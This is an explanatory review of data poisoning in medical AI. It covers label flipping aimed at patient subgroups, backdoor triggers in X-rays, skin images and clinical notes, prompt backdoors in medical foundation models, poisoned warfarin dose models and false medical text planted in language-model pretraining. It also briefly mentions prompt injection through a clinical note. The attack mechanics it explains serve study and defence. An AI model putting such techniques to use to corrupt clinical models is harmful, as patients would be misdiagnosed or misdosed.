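# Data Poisoning and Algorithmic Transparency in Medical AI

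## What is data poisoning, and where does medical AI get its data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data so that the finished system makes errors its developer does not notice. An attacker can add false items, alter existing ones or change their labels. In medicine the training data are scans, patient records and text, and many people handle them before a model reaches a clinic.

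*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) opens its threat analysis with a hypothetical case. A hospital network uses a radiology model to detect early lung cancer, and the model misses cancers more often in some demographic groups than in others. Nobody raises an alarm, because doctors already know of such disparities in care. The cause is about 250 images, or 0.025% of the million in the training set, that an insider added during routine data contributions. Researchers find the pattern only years later, after patients have been diagnosed late.

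### Three kinds of medical AI

An image classifier takes a scan or a photograph of tissue and returns a label, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A model built on patient records uses the entries in a hospital's electronic files (age, vital signs, laboratory values, earlier diagnoses) to estimate a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis. A language model takes text and continues it a word or part of a word at a time. Hospitals use language models to draft clinical notes, and patients ask them medical questions.

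All of these systems learn by the same basic method. The developer shows the model examples and measures its errors with a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the loss is small. This procedure does not check whether the examples are true.

### The path of the data

Training data for medical AI begins with ordinary clinical work. A technician stores a scan in the hospital's image archive, a pathology laboratory photographs tissue, and doctors and nurses fill in the record. Analysts and research coordinators later extract batches of this data for training. Abtahi and colleagues treat people in all of these support roles as possible attackers, because their jobs already let them add or change data without needing access to the model's code. Patients also contribute when an AI scribe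 turns a consultation into a written note, since their account enters the record and may later be used for training.

Many more people contribute to the data used to train language models. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), BioBERT, an early medical language model, learned from biomedical articles, and GatorTron learned from clinical records stripped of patients' identities. General-purpose models learn largely from web pages, which anyone can write. Some publishers also distribute datasets as lists of web addresses. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace what later users download from it.

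An image classifier also needs a label for every scan, which can mean labelling hundreds of thousands of images. The experiments in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used three public chest X-ray collections, which hold 26,684, 224,316 and 377,110 images. Radiologists can supply the labels, or software can extract them from written reports. Anyone able to edit the label file can poison the model without touching an image, and the edits are hard to spot because physicians disagree with one another and automatic labellers make mistakes.

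Developers of record-based models often take the label from the record itself, such as a later diagnosis code, so the person who enters the code is also a labeller. Language models need no separate labels in their first stage of training because they learn to predict the next word, so whoever writes the text also writes the correct answers. Bad labels are often hard to trace to their source. Publishers frequently release clinical text datasets with an incomplete history, as *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) notes, and describe their labelling steps in prose that no program can audit.

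Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. Most hospitals leave it to companies and university laboratories and reuse the result. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes medical foundation models, large models that learn from medical images paired with captions and that others adapt to particular tasks. One of them, BioMedCLIP, learned from millions of such pairs. For language models, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that having medical experts screen all the training text would be impractical and prohibitively expensive. The people who can alter data at this stage are mostly strangers to the hospital: web authors, dataset publishers and the staff of the pretraining team.

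Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as one hospital's discharge notes. The hospital's own analysts prepare this data. Developers of language models also collect ratings of a model's answers and train it to favour those that people rate highly, which gives each rater some influence.

A hospital may instead outsource all of a model's training. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes developers who train from scratch, developers who fine-tune a downloaded model, and customers who send their data to an outside firm and receive a finished model. A malicious firm controls all of the training, and the customer can only test the finished model. Attackers can also bypass the data and edit a model's parameters directly, which security researchers call model poisoning. Goh and colleagues warn that a hospital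 could download such a model from a public repository.

Several hospitals may also train one model together through federated learning, in which they share model updates but not patient data. Each hospital can influence the joint model with data that the others cannot inspect.

Training can continue after deployment, on newly archived scans or clinicians' corrections, so the technicians and clinicians who work with the system supply its next training set. Retraining also gives an attacker time to study the released model before preparing poisoned data, and NIST traces several attacks on systems outside medicine to retraining.

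### Poisoning as two nested problems

Cinà and colleagues give poisoning a mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation, let $D$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisoned samples (the items that the attacker has placed or changed), $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. The developer solves

$$\theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\ \theta).$$

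In words, the developer picks the parameters that give the smallest loss over the clean and poisoned data together, without knowing which items are which. The attacker has a different objective, $A$, and solves

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta}\ A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The attacker picks the poisoned samples so that the developer's normal training produces a model that serves the attacker's purpose.

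For an attacker who wants general damage, $A$ is simply the model's loss on clean data held back for checking. A selective attacker wants the sum of two losses to be small:

$$L(V,\ \theta^*) + L(V_t,\ \theta^*).$$

The set $V$ holds ordinary cases with their correct answers, and $V_t$ holds the targeted cases with the answers the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary cases, which helps hide the attack, while the second pushes the model towards the attacker's answers on the targeted cases.

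The attacker can influence $\theta$ only by changing $D_p$. Finding the best poison is hard because each change to $D_p$ leads to a different trained model, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of a whole training run. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an iterative method that trains a model on the current poisoned set, uses that model to improve the poison, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation for large neural networks, so many researchers study attackers who skip the optimisation and just flip labels or stamp a fixed pattern on some images. Cinà and colleagues note that a fixed pattern needs little computation but may work less well and be easier to detect.

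The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and so determines the contents of $A$ and $\Delta$. Researchers often test the worst case, a "white-box" attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model. A hospital technician would know far less, but could train a stand-in model on similar scans, prepare poison against it and hope the effect carries over. Some attackers have no control over labels, because a radiologist assigns them afterwards. These attackers have to change an image so slightly that its correct label still fits, which is called clean-label poisoning.

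### General damage, chosen targets and backdoors

Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy, which NIST calls availability poisoning, is the easiest kind to notice. An attacker who flips labels may need to corrupt a large share of the data, and the model then scores worse on the developer's standard performance measures. A medical model with visibly poor results is unlikely to reach patients.

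Poisoning aimed at one topic or group leaves most results intact. Kulkarni and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the lung cancer case. In the smallest of their three X-ray collections, they targeted one group of patients at a time, chosen by sex, age or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding" without altering the images. On test images with unaltered labels, the resulting models missed more pneumonia in most of the targeted groups, and much of the effect carried over to patients in the other two collections.

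A separate test set with trustworthy labels, analysed group by group, would reveal the extra missed diagnoses in the targeted group, so Kulkarni and colleagues' description of these attacks as undetectable is too strong as a general claim. They had also flipped labels in the validation images, which developers use to check progress, so a check against those images would have counted many missed pneumonias as correct answers. An attack on a small group is also harder to notice, because the extra misses barely change the average over all patients.

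A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned samples, that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a small patch on a scan, faint noise across the whole image, a word in a note or a feature of the patient. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label. Khan and colleagues write the training loss as the sum of two parts, one for clean images with their true labels and one for triggered images with the attacker's label. The model can make both parts small by classifying clean images correctly and giving the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present.

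A backdoor usually requires the attacker to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to add the trigger to an input when the model is in use. If the trigger is a feature the patient already has, the attacker can skip the second step. Such a backdoor is hard to distinguish from an attack on a patient group, and the lung cancer case could be classified as either.

Researchers describe the result of an attack with two figures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, meaning those without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose a poisoned model reads 940 of 1,000 ordinary scans correctly and calls 180 of 200 triggered cancer scans healthy. Its clean accuracy is 94% and its attack success rate is 90%. Some of those missed cancers may be errors the model would have made without the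 poison. If an unpoisoned model misses 20 of the same 200 cancers, the poison accounts for 80 percentage points of the success rate and ordinary error for the other 10. Studies also differ in which inputs they count as targeted, so their success rates are not always comparable.

### What poisoning is not

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and makes small changes to a particular scan or text at the time of use so that a sound model misreads it. The model still reads the original scan as usual. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so it affects every later input of the kind the attacker chose. A backdoor trigger also appears at the time of use, but an unpoisoned model would not have learned to respond to it.

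Prompt injection is a problem of language models, which receive instructions and data in a single stream. A user may type an instruction that overrides the developer's, or a third party may hide one in a document that the model later reads. Goh and colleagues give the example of an instruction hidden in an imported clinical note in a system connected to patient records. Prompt injection does not change the model's parameters. Neither does planting a false document in a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and answers from them.

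Accidental flaws in data can do as much harm as an attack. Su-In Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told UW News (2025) about her laboratory's study of models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The developers claimed accuracy of 99% or close to 100% on some datasets, but accuracy dropped sharply on images from other hospitals. The models had relied on text marks in the corners of the images. Such a mark works much like a backdoor trigger, but NIST leaves accidental flaws out of its taxonomy because they involve no adversary.

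Bias can also arise from data that are correct but unrepresentative. Five radiology societies warn in their 2024 statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, that a model is more likely to be biased when its training data do not resemble the patients doctors use it on. If a training set contains few scans of older women, the model may perform poorly on them even though every label is correct. Adding more scans of older women would help with this problem, but adding scans to a dataset with flipped labels helps only if the new labels are correct.

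A hospital that sees only the errors may be unable to tell which of these causes produced them. To find out, it would need the data's provenance, a record of where the data came from and who changed them.

### The layers of transparency

Provenance is one part of algorithmic transparency, which means disclosing how a system was built, from what data, how it performs and why it gives its outputs. Some researchers regard this disclosure as a condition of safe deployment, but transparency "is not one thing", as Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*. For data, it means documenting sources, labels and later changes. For the model, it covers the design, the parameters and the preparation of inputs. For performance, it means telling hospitals how accurate the system is, for which patients and under what conditions, and where it is known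 to fail. For an individual output, a developer can explain why the model gave that result, for example with a heat map over a scan. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, use "transparency" only for disclosure about the system and "explainability" for evidence that comes with a single output. The distinction matters because a vendor can attach a heat map to every scan without disclosing who contributed the training images.

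## How does poisoned data change a model that reads scans or patient records?

To plant a backdoor in a chest X-ray model, an attacker chooses a target label, such as "no finding". The attacker adds a trigger, perhaps a white square in one corner, to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to the target. When the developer unknowingly trains the model on the mix of altered and unaltered images, it learns to associate the trigger with the target label.

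Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, write the resulting two-part loss as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\,\eta(y)\big).$$

$f_\theta$ is the model, $D_c$ holds the clean images and $D_p$ holds the images the attacker picked. The function $B$ adds the trigger to an image, and $\eta$ replaces the image's true label with the target label. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_p$ set how much the clean and poisoned images count. A developer who doesn't know about the poison counts every image equally, but an attacker who runs the training can raise $\lambda_p$.

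The model can make both sums small because the trigger never appears in the clean images. A toy model makes this easier to see. Suppose its score for pneumonia is $a(x) + v\,t$, where $a(x)$ depends on the anatomy, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and $v$ is a parameter. The model converts the score into a probability of pneumonia, $p$. If the attacker's target is "no finding" and every image counts equally, the slope of the standard loss with respect to $v$ is

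$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}=\sum_{i\in D_p} p_i .$$

Clean images have $t=0$, so only triggered images contribute to this sum, however many clean images there are. Training therefore lowers $v$ until the model gives triggered images a probability close to zero, and its predictions on clean images stay the same.

A real network isn't given $t$ as an input and must learn to detect the trigger from pixels. This takes several examples, but a fixed pattern is much easier to learn than the varied appearance of pneumonia. If the attacker relabelled the same few images without adding the trigger, the many similar scans with correct labels would mostly cancel the effect.

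### A worked example, and why validation misses the backdoor

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 3,000 show pneumonia. An attacker takes 100 of the pneumonia scans, puts a white square in the lower left corner of each and changes their labels to "no finding". A developer trains one model on the altered set. A second model, trained on the original data, serves as a comparison.

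On 2,000 new scans without the square, the unpoisoned model classifies 1,800 correctly and the poisoned model 1,798, so clean accuracy is 90.0% and 89.9%. The attacker then adds the square to 500 new pneumonia scans. The poisoned model labels 475 of them "no finding", an attack success rate of 95%. The unpoisoned model misses the pneumonia in 50 of the same scans, with or without the square.

The developer usually checks the model by holding back part of the data, perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and scoring the model on it. About ten of those images will be poisoned. The model labels them "no finding", which matches their false labels, so the developer counts them as correct. If a radiologist relabelled all 1,000 images, the ten would count as errors and accuracy would drop by one percentage point, too little to raise suspicion. A test set from another hospital would contain no squares,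 so nothing would trigger the backdoor. Enlarging such a test set does not help, because a clean test measures only the first of the two sums.

### Early attacks on patient records and drug doses

Research on poisoning medical data began with models much simpler than today's image classifiers. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, designed a procedure that generates false records for an attacker to add to a training set. They tested it on six learning algorithms and five health datasets. The false records could push the model towards one chosen class or cause errors of any kind. The attacker needed only summary statistics of the training data. In some cases the attack worked without any access to the dataset, though less well.

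The damage from crude tampering depends heavily on the algorithm. In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020), researchers altered the vital status in up to 30% of a patient-monitoring system's training data. With 30% altered, accuracy fell by 2.15% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and by 28.21% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Such simple models are still used for small clinical datasets, and researchers still study attacks on them. For example, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) includes 683 breast biopsy records among its test data.

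An attacker has more freedom with a dose calculator, which returns a number, than with a model that chooses between labels. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression models that predict a patient's weekly dose of the blood thinner warfarin from demographic data, two genes and other medicines. They drew 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients. Linear regression picks the weights that minimise the average squared error, so a record whose dose is ten units off the line counts a hundred times as much as one that is one unit off. A few extreme records can therefore tilt the line.

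Their strongest attack adjusted the invented patients' features and doses together, retraining the model after each change to see which direction did more damage. When invented patients made up 20% of the training set, the recommended dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half and at least 359% for a tenth. These figures are for LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The median dose before the attack was 30 milligrams a week, and an increase of 139% would raise it to about 72. With 8% of the training set poisoned, the dose changed by at least 75% for half of patients.

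The attacker did not need the hospital's own records. When Jagielski and colleagues prepared the poison on a substitute set of patients, it caused between 0.93 and 1.3 times as much error as the original attack. They also built a much faster attack that needed only basic statistics of the data, and on one type of regression it did about as much harm as the slower attack. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, later designed another attack that required no inside knowledge of the model and applied it to a medical case.

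The warfarin attack needs no trigger because it changes the dose for nearly everyone, which also makes it easy to notice. Any test on clean records would reveal the larger errors, and a pharmacist would probably question a dose that had more than doubled. The attack therefore matters mainly for systems that retrain automatically on incoming records and deploy the new version before anyone tests it.

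### Triggers hidden in scans and clinical notes

A radiologist can easily see a white square, so later researchers looked for triggers that blend into the image. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) hides the trigger in the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, some describing broad changes in brightness and others fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases determine most of a picture's layout, so an attacker can change the amplitudes somewhat without moving any organ or lesion.

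The attacker takes an everyday photograph as the source of the trigger and mixes its amplitudes into those of the medical image, for the low frequencies only:

$$A' = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{scan}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{photo}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.15$, the photograph supplies 15% of the new amplitude. The attacker then combines this amplitude with the scan's original phases and converts them back into an image. This leaves a faint shift in tone across the whole picture rather than in one place, so a heat map over the scan did not reveal it.

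Feng and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks. The first used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, with 10% of the images poisoned. The model assigned 99.5% of triggered images to the attacker's class, and its accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for an unpoisoned model. A plain white square used as the trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time on the same data, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less successful.

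The other two tasks were harder to attack. Feng and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training data for a model that outlines kidney tumours on CT scans, and the model then marked 71.4% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney. They poisoned 20% of the data for a model that draws boxes around artefacts in endoscopy video, but this changed only 16.6% of the boxes. The three rates count different things (images, pixels and boxes), but the endoscopy result shows that a method can succeed almost perfectly on classification and mostly fail on another task.

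When Feng and colleagues mixed other photographs into the images, 83% of the altered images also set off the first version of this backdoor. They cut the rate to 7% by adding training images that were altered with other photographs but correctly labelled. To avoid accidental activation, an attacker therefore has to plant additional data or control the training.

In text, a trigger can be a couple of letters, such as "mn" or "cf". *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) inserted short strings like these into intensive-care notes to attack language models that read the notes and predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The training data covered 14,068 hospital visits, 1,852 of which ended in death. Across four models, the attack success rate was between 88% and 91%.

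Performance on clean notes, measured by AUC, changed by no more than 0.01 in three models and rose from 0.83 to 0.86 in the fourth. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the two directions of the attack separately on one model. Changing predictions from death to survival and from survival to death both succeeded in 90.3% of cases. The second result is stronger evidence that the trigger works. About 88% of the test patients survived, so even an unpoisoned model leans towards predicting survival. It would miss many of the deaths without any trigger, but it would be unlikely to predict death for 90% of the survivors.

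This attack requires changing how the model is trained as well as tampering with notes. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the loss that made some of the model's attention heads, the components that weigh words against one another, concentrate on the trigger. Someone who can only edit records cannot change the loss, so the experiment represents an attack by a dishonest model supplier. It does not show how well the same triggers would work if the attacker could only alter the data.

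### Backdoors in a learned prompt

A medical foundation model such as BioMedCLIP has two parts, an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a scan $x$, the model compares it with one sentence $t_i$ for each possible label, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the name of a tissue, and returns the label whose sentence is most similar:

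$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(t_i)\big).$$

The wording of these sentences affects accuracy. In prompt learning, the developer replaces the hand-written words with a short series of numbers and trains only those numbers, leaving both encoders unchanged. This requires few images and little computing power, so it suits hospitals with small labelled datasets.

Hanif and colleagues found that such a small change is enough to insert a backdoor. Their method, BAPLe, trains the prompt together with the trigger, which is faint noise over the whole image plus a small patch in the corner. At each step, the attacker adjusts the prompt and the noise to reduce the two-part loss, then trims the noise so that it changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attack alters 0.1% of the model's parameters.

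Poisoning eight training images was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. The training set held 288 images, 32 for each of nine tissue classes. Hanif and colleagues call this a 5% poisoning rate, but eight out of 288 is 2.8%, so the percentages in their next experiment may also be approximate. That experiment varied the share of poisoned images, using one model and the same tissue dataset. The attack succeeded 58.6% of the time at 1%, 71.9% at 2%, 95.2% at 3% and 99.9% at 5%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 90.8% up to a share of 15% and fell to 84.7% at 30%.

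Khan and colleagues later repeated the attack on the same four foundation models and six datasets. MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays and their reports, BioMedCLIP on many kinds of captioned medical images, and PLIP and QuiltNet on microscope images of tissue. Three datasets contain chest X-rays (COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC) and three contain tissue images (Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath). The table shows clean accuracy with an unpoisoned prompt, taken from the 2024 study, and Khan and colleagues' own results with a poisoned prompt. Their attack success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class, so it is stricter than a simple count of triggered images.

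| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned prompt | Clean accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |
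| PLIP | Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 96.4% |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 96.8% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

The attack worked in all twelve pairings, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. MedCLIP lost 11 percentage points on MIMIC. A developer who compared the poisoned prompt with a clean one would notice the drop, but a hospital that received only the poisoned prompt might conclude that the task was hard. Several of the models are too inaccurate for clinical use even without poison. BioMedCLIP classified barely a third of the MIMIC images correctly. The results are most worrying for the tissue models and the COVID task, where an unpoisoned prompt performs well and a poisoned one looks almost the same.

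Khan and colleagues then tested whether backdoors transfer between foundation models. They trained a prompt and its noise on one model, applied both unchanged to another, and compared the success rate with that of an attack trained directly on the second model. The success rate was less than 10 percentage points lower when backdoors moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, but it dropped considerably in the opposite direction. Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet varied widely by dataset, from weakest on Kather to strongest on DigestPath, and direction made little difference.

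On DigestPath, however, the transferred prompts also substantially reduced accuracy on clean images. A hospital that tried such a prompt on its own images would see poor results and probably discard it, so the prompts most likely to spread are those that preserve both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy in the new model.

In both teams' scenarios, the attacker is a company that prepares prompts for hospitals or, in the newer paper, someone who uploads prompts to a public repository. Checking the hospital's data would not expose the attack, because the attacker adds the poison after the hospital supplies its images. A technician who can only add images to an archive could not carry out the full attack, because the noise and the prompt have to be trained together. Khan and colleagues also propose a method, DePLe, for repairing a suspect prompt.

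### Who could add the trigger to a patient's scan?

Nearly all of these backdoors do nothing until someone adds the trigger to a patient's image or notes. The access they need depends on the kind of trigger.

A visible patch is the easiest trigger to imagine as a physical object. Radiographers already place markers beside patients to show left and right, and Hanif and colleagues chose patches that resemble marks found in ordinary medical images. In their tests on one tissue model, the patch without the noise succeeded 82.8% of the time. But they added it digitally, at the same size and in the same place on every image. They did not test how often the attack would succeed with a metal marker on an X-ray table, which would vary in position, angle and brightness.

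An attacker must control the digital file to add noise or change its frequencies. They could gain that control by compromising the scanner's software, the image archive or the connection between the archive and the AI system. A dishonest vendor whose software prepares images for the model would already have it. In the same tests, noise without the patch succeeded 93.7% of the time, so an attacker with this access doesn't need a visible mark.

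It is far easier to insert a trigger into clinical notes. Anyone who writes in the record can type two letters such as "CF", and staff often copy text from one note to the next. But clinicians also use "CF" to mean cystic fibrosis, so the backdoor could activate for patients the attacker didn't intend to affect, and a cluster of odd predictions might lead someone to discover it.

A person who can alter a patient's scan arguably has simpler ways to cause harm than a backdoor, such as swapping the scan for another patient's or mounting an evasion attack, which needs no poisoned training data. A backdoor has some advantages over both. The same pattern works on many scans without new computation for each, and the radiologist who opens the file sees the right patient's anatomy. These advantages matter most to an attacker who wants to affect many patients over a long period, since poisoning the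 training data months in advance seems a roundabout way to harm a single patient.

### Attacks that need no added trigger

An attacker can avoid the second step by choosing patients who already share some feature. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) developed a general method for making a model misclassify unaltered inputs from a chosen part of the population. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence against such attacks is possible.

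Kulkarni and colleagues tested a medical version of this attack, using age and sex to select the patients whose labels they flipped. Without a distinctive trigger, an attacker has to flip a large share of the group's labels. Images of patients under 20 made up about 6% of the training set, and these patients were the most vulnerable age group. With half of their pneumonia labels flipped, the model still missed pneumonia 4 percentage points less often in them than in patients overall. With three quarters flipped, it missed pneumonia 5 points more often in them than in patients overall. Neither difference from patients overall was statistically significant, but the rise in missed cases within the group was.

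Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a careful attacker could raise the targeted group's miss rate only until it equals the average. A hospital that compared groups would then find no disparity, because the attack would only have removed the group's earlier advantage. To detect the attack, the hospital would need to know how well an unpoisoned model performs on those patients.

The AUC, which developers often report, was also a poor measure of the damage. For patients under 20, it did not change significantly even with three quarters of the labels flipped. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If poisoning lowers the scores of all the young patients with pneumonia by a similar amount, they may still rank above healthy young patients but fall below the fixed score at which the system raises an alert.

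Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 also increased missed cases among those aged 40 to 60, presumably because the two groups' X-rays look alike. An attacker who selects patients by age therefore has limited control over which patients are harmed, and each additional group affected makes the change in overall accuracy larger.

A rarer and more visible feature, such as a particular implant, would give the attacker tighter control and would work more like a backdoor trigger. This difference matters in the hypothetical lung cancer case, where 250 poisoned images out of a million were enough. Abtahi and colleagues support that case with studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples planted a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset, but those figures are hard to apply to a broad demographic group. If the million images included 10,000 cancers in the targeted group, 250 false labels would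 affect 2.5% of them, half the lowest rate that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. If the attacker instead chose an implant that appeared in only 300 of the cancer scans, the same 250 labels would reverse most of what the model could learn about those patients.

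## How does false medical text change what a language model says?

A language model that has learned a false claim about a drug may repeat it whenever someone asks about that drug, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training. A poisoned scan classifier, by contrast, usually needs a trigger before it gives wrong results.

A language model's loss is smallest when the probabilities it predicts for the next token (a word or part of a word) match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose a sentence opening such as "the usual treatment for this condition is" appears $n$ times with a true continuation and $m$ times with a false one. If the model gives the false continuation probability $q$, its loss on those passages is

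$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\,n\log(1-q)\;-\;m\log q,$$

which is smallest at $q = m/(n+m)$. With 18,000 true passages and 2,000 false ones, the false continuation gets a probability of 10%. The rest of the training set does not appear in the formula, so an attacker can do the most with few documents by choosing a topic on which people have written little.

This is a simplification, because a real model uses the same parameters for similar sentences instead of learning each one separately. True statements elsewhere can therefore weaken a false claim, and the false claim can also affect answers to related questions.

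### False articles in pretraining data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million mentions of these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

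The supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper sorts the parts of The Pile by whether outsiders could have added false text when the data were collected. It lists these parts as vulnerable:

- Common Crawl, which holds copies of web pages
- OpenWebText, a web collection filtered only by votes on Reddit
- GitHub, StackExchange and Hacker News, where users post files or comments
- subtitles that users uploaded to YouTube and OpenSubtitles

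The stable parts include PubMed's abstracts and articles, court opinions, patents and books published before 1919. Most mentions of the medical topics came from PubMed. The software company AMPLYFI puts the vulnerable share at 27.4%. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, but they accept that vandalism timed to coincide with a data download could get through. "Stable" means only that a text is hard to tamper with, so stable text can still be outdated. PubMed, for example, still holds articles recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

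The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, write false medical articles averaging 600 tokens. They substituted these for some of the ordinary training text, without putting any on the web. They produced 5,000 articles for each attacked topic. A batch of 50,000 covered ten topics and cost less than $100, so the other ten topics in each field could serve as controls.

A real attacker would first have to get the false articles into the training set. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team's Eric Oermann works, describes hiding them in web pages as invisible code. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections as another way in and developed a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. Alber and colleagues assumed in their simulation that the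 false articles would get through.

Seven models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained only on clean data. For each of the other six, false articles on one medical field made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Models with 4 billion parameters were also trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with a much smaller share of false text.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model a short opening, such as a topic's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had it write at least 30 more tokens. Clinicians then reviewed hundreds of these passages without knowing which model had written each one, according to Tian and Rizoiu (2026) in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

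At the two higher doses, the poisoned models wrote more harmful text about the attacked topics and about medical topics that the false articles did not target. The researchers then lowered the dose, using vaccine misinformation. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, raised harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained wrong information at this dose.

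The 4.8% rise is almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% in a rate near 7% would be about a third of a percentage point, too small to detect by reading hundreds of passages.

The evidence for an effect at this lowest dose is fairly weak. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, so if the poison did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 26 tries. Alber and colleagues describe 0.001% as the smallest dose at which they found a significant effect, so they picked it out from several. The harm at 0.5% and 1% is better established than the lowest dose that causes it.

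Some accounts overstate the study. Most answers were still harmless at a poisoning level of 0.001%, but Tangermann writes that the "entire thing falls apart" at that level. The team trained its own small models from scratch, but NYU Langone's summary says it injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. They added an instruction to follow the best evidence, supplied a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned one model on 16,407 medical questions with correct answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful text. But the models had never been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents, so the first two methods had little chance of working. The test of PubMed abstracts also used only about 30 prompts, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

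### False answers in fine-tuning data

An attacker who controls fine-tuning can do far more damage with far less text. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 discharge notes for training and 200 for testing, all from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They first used GPT-4 to shorten the notes from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696.

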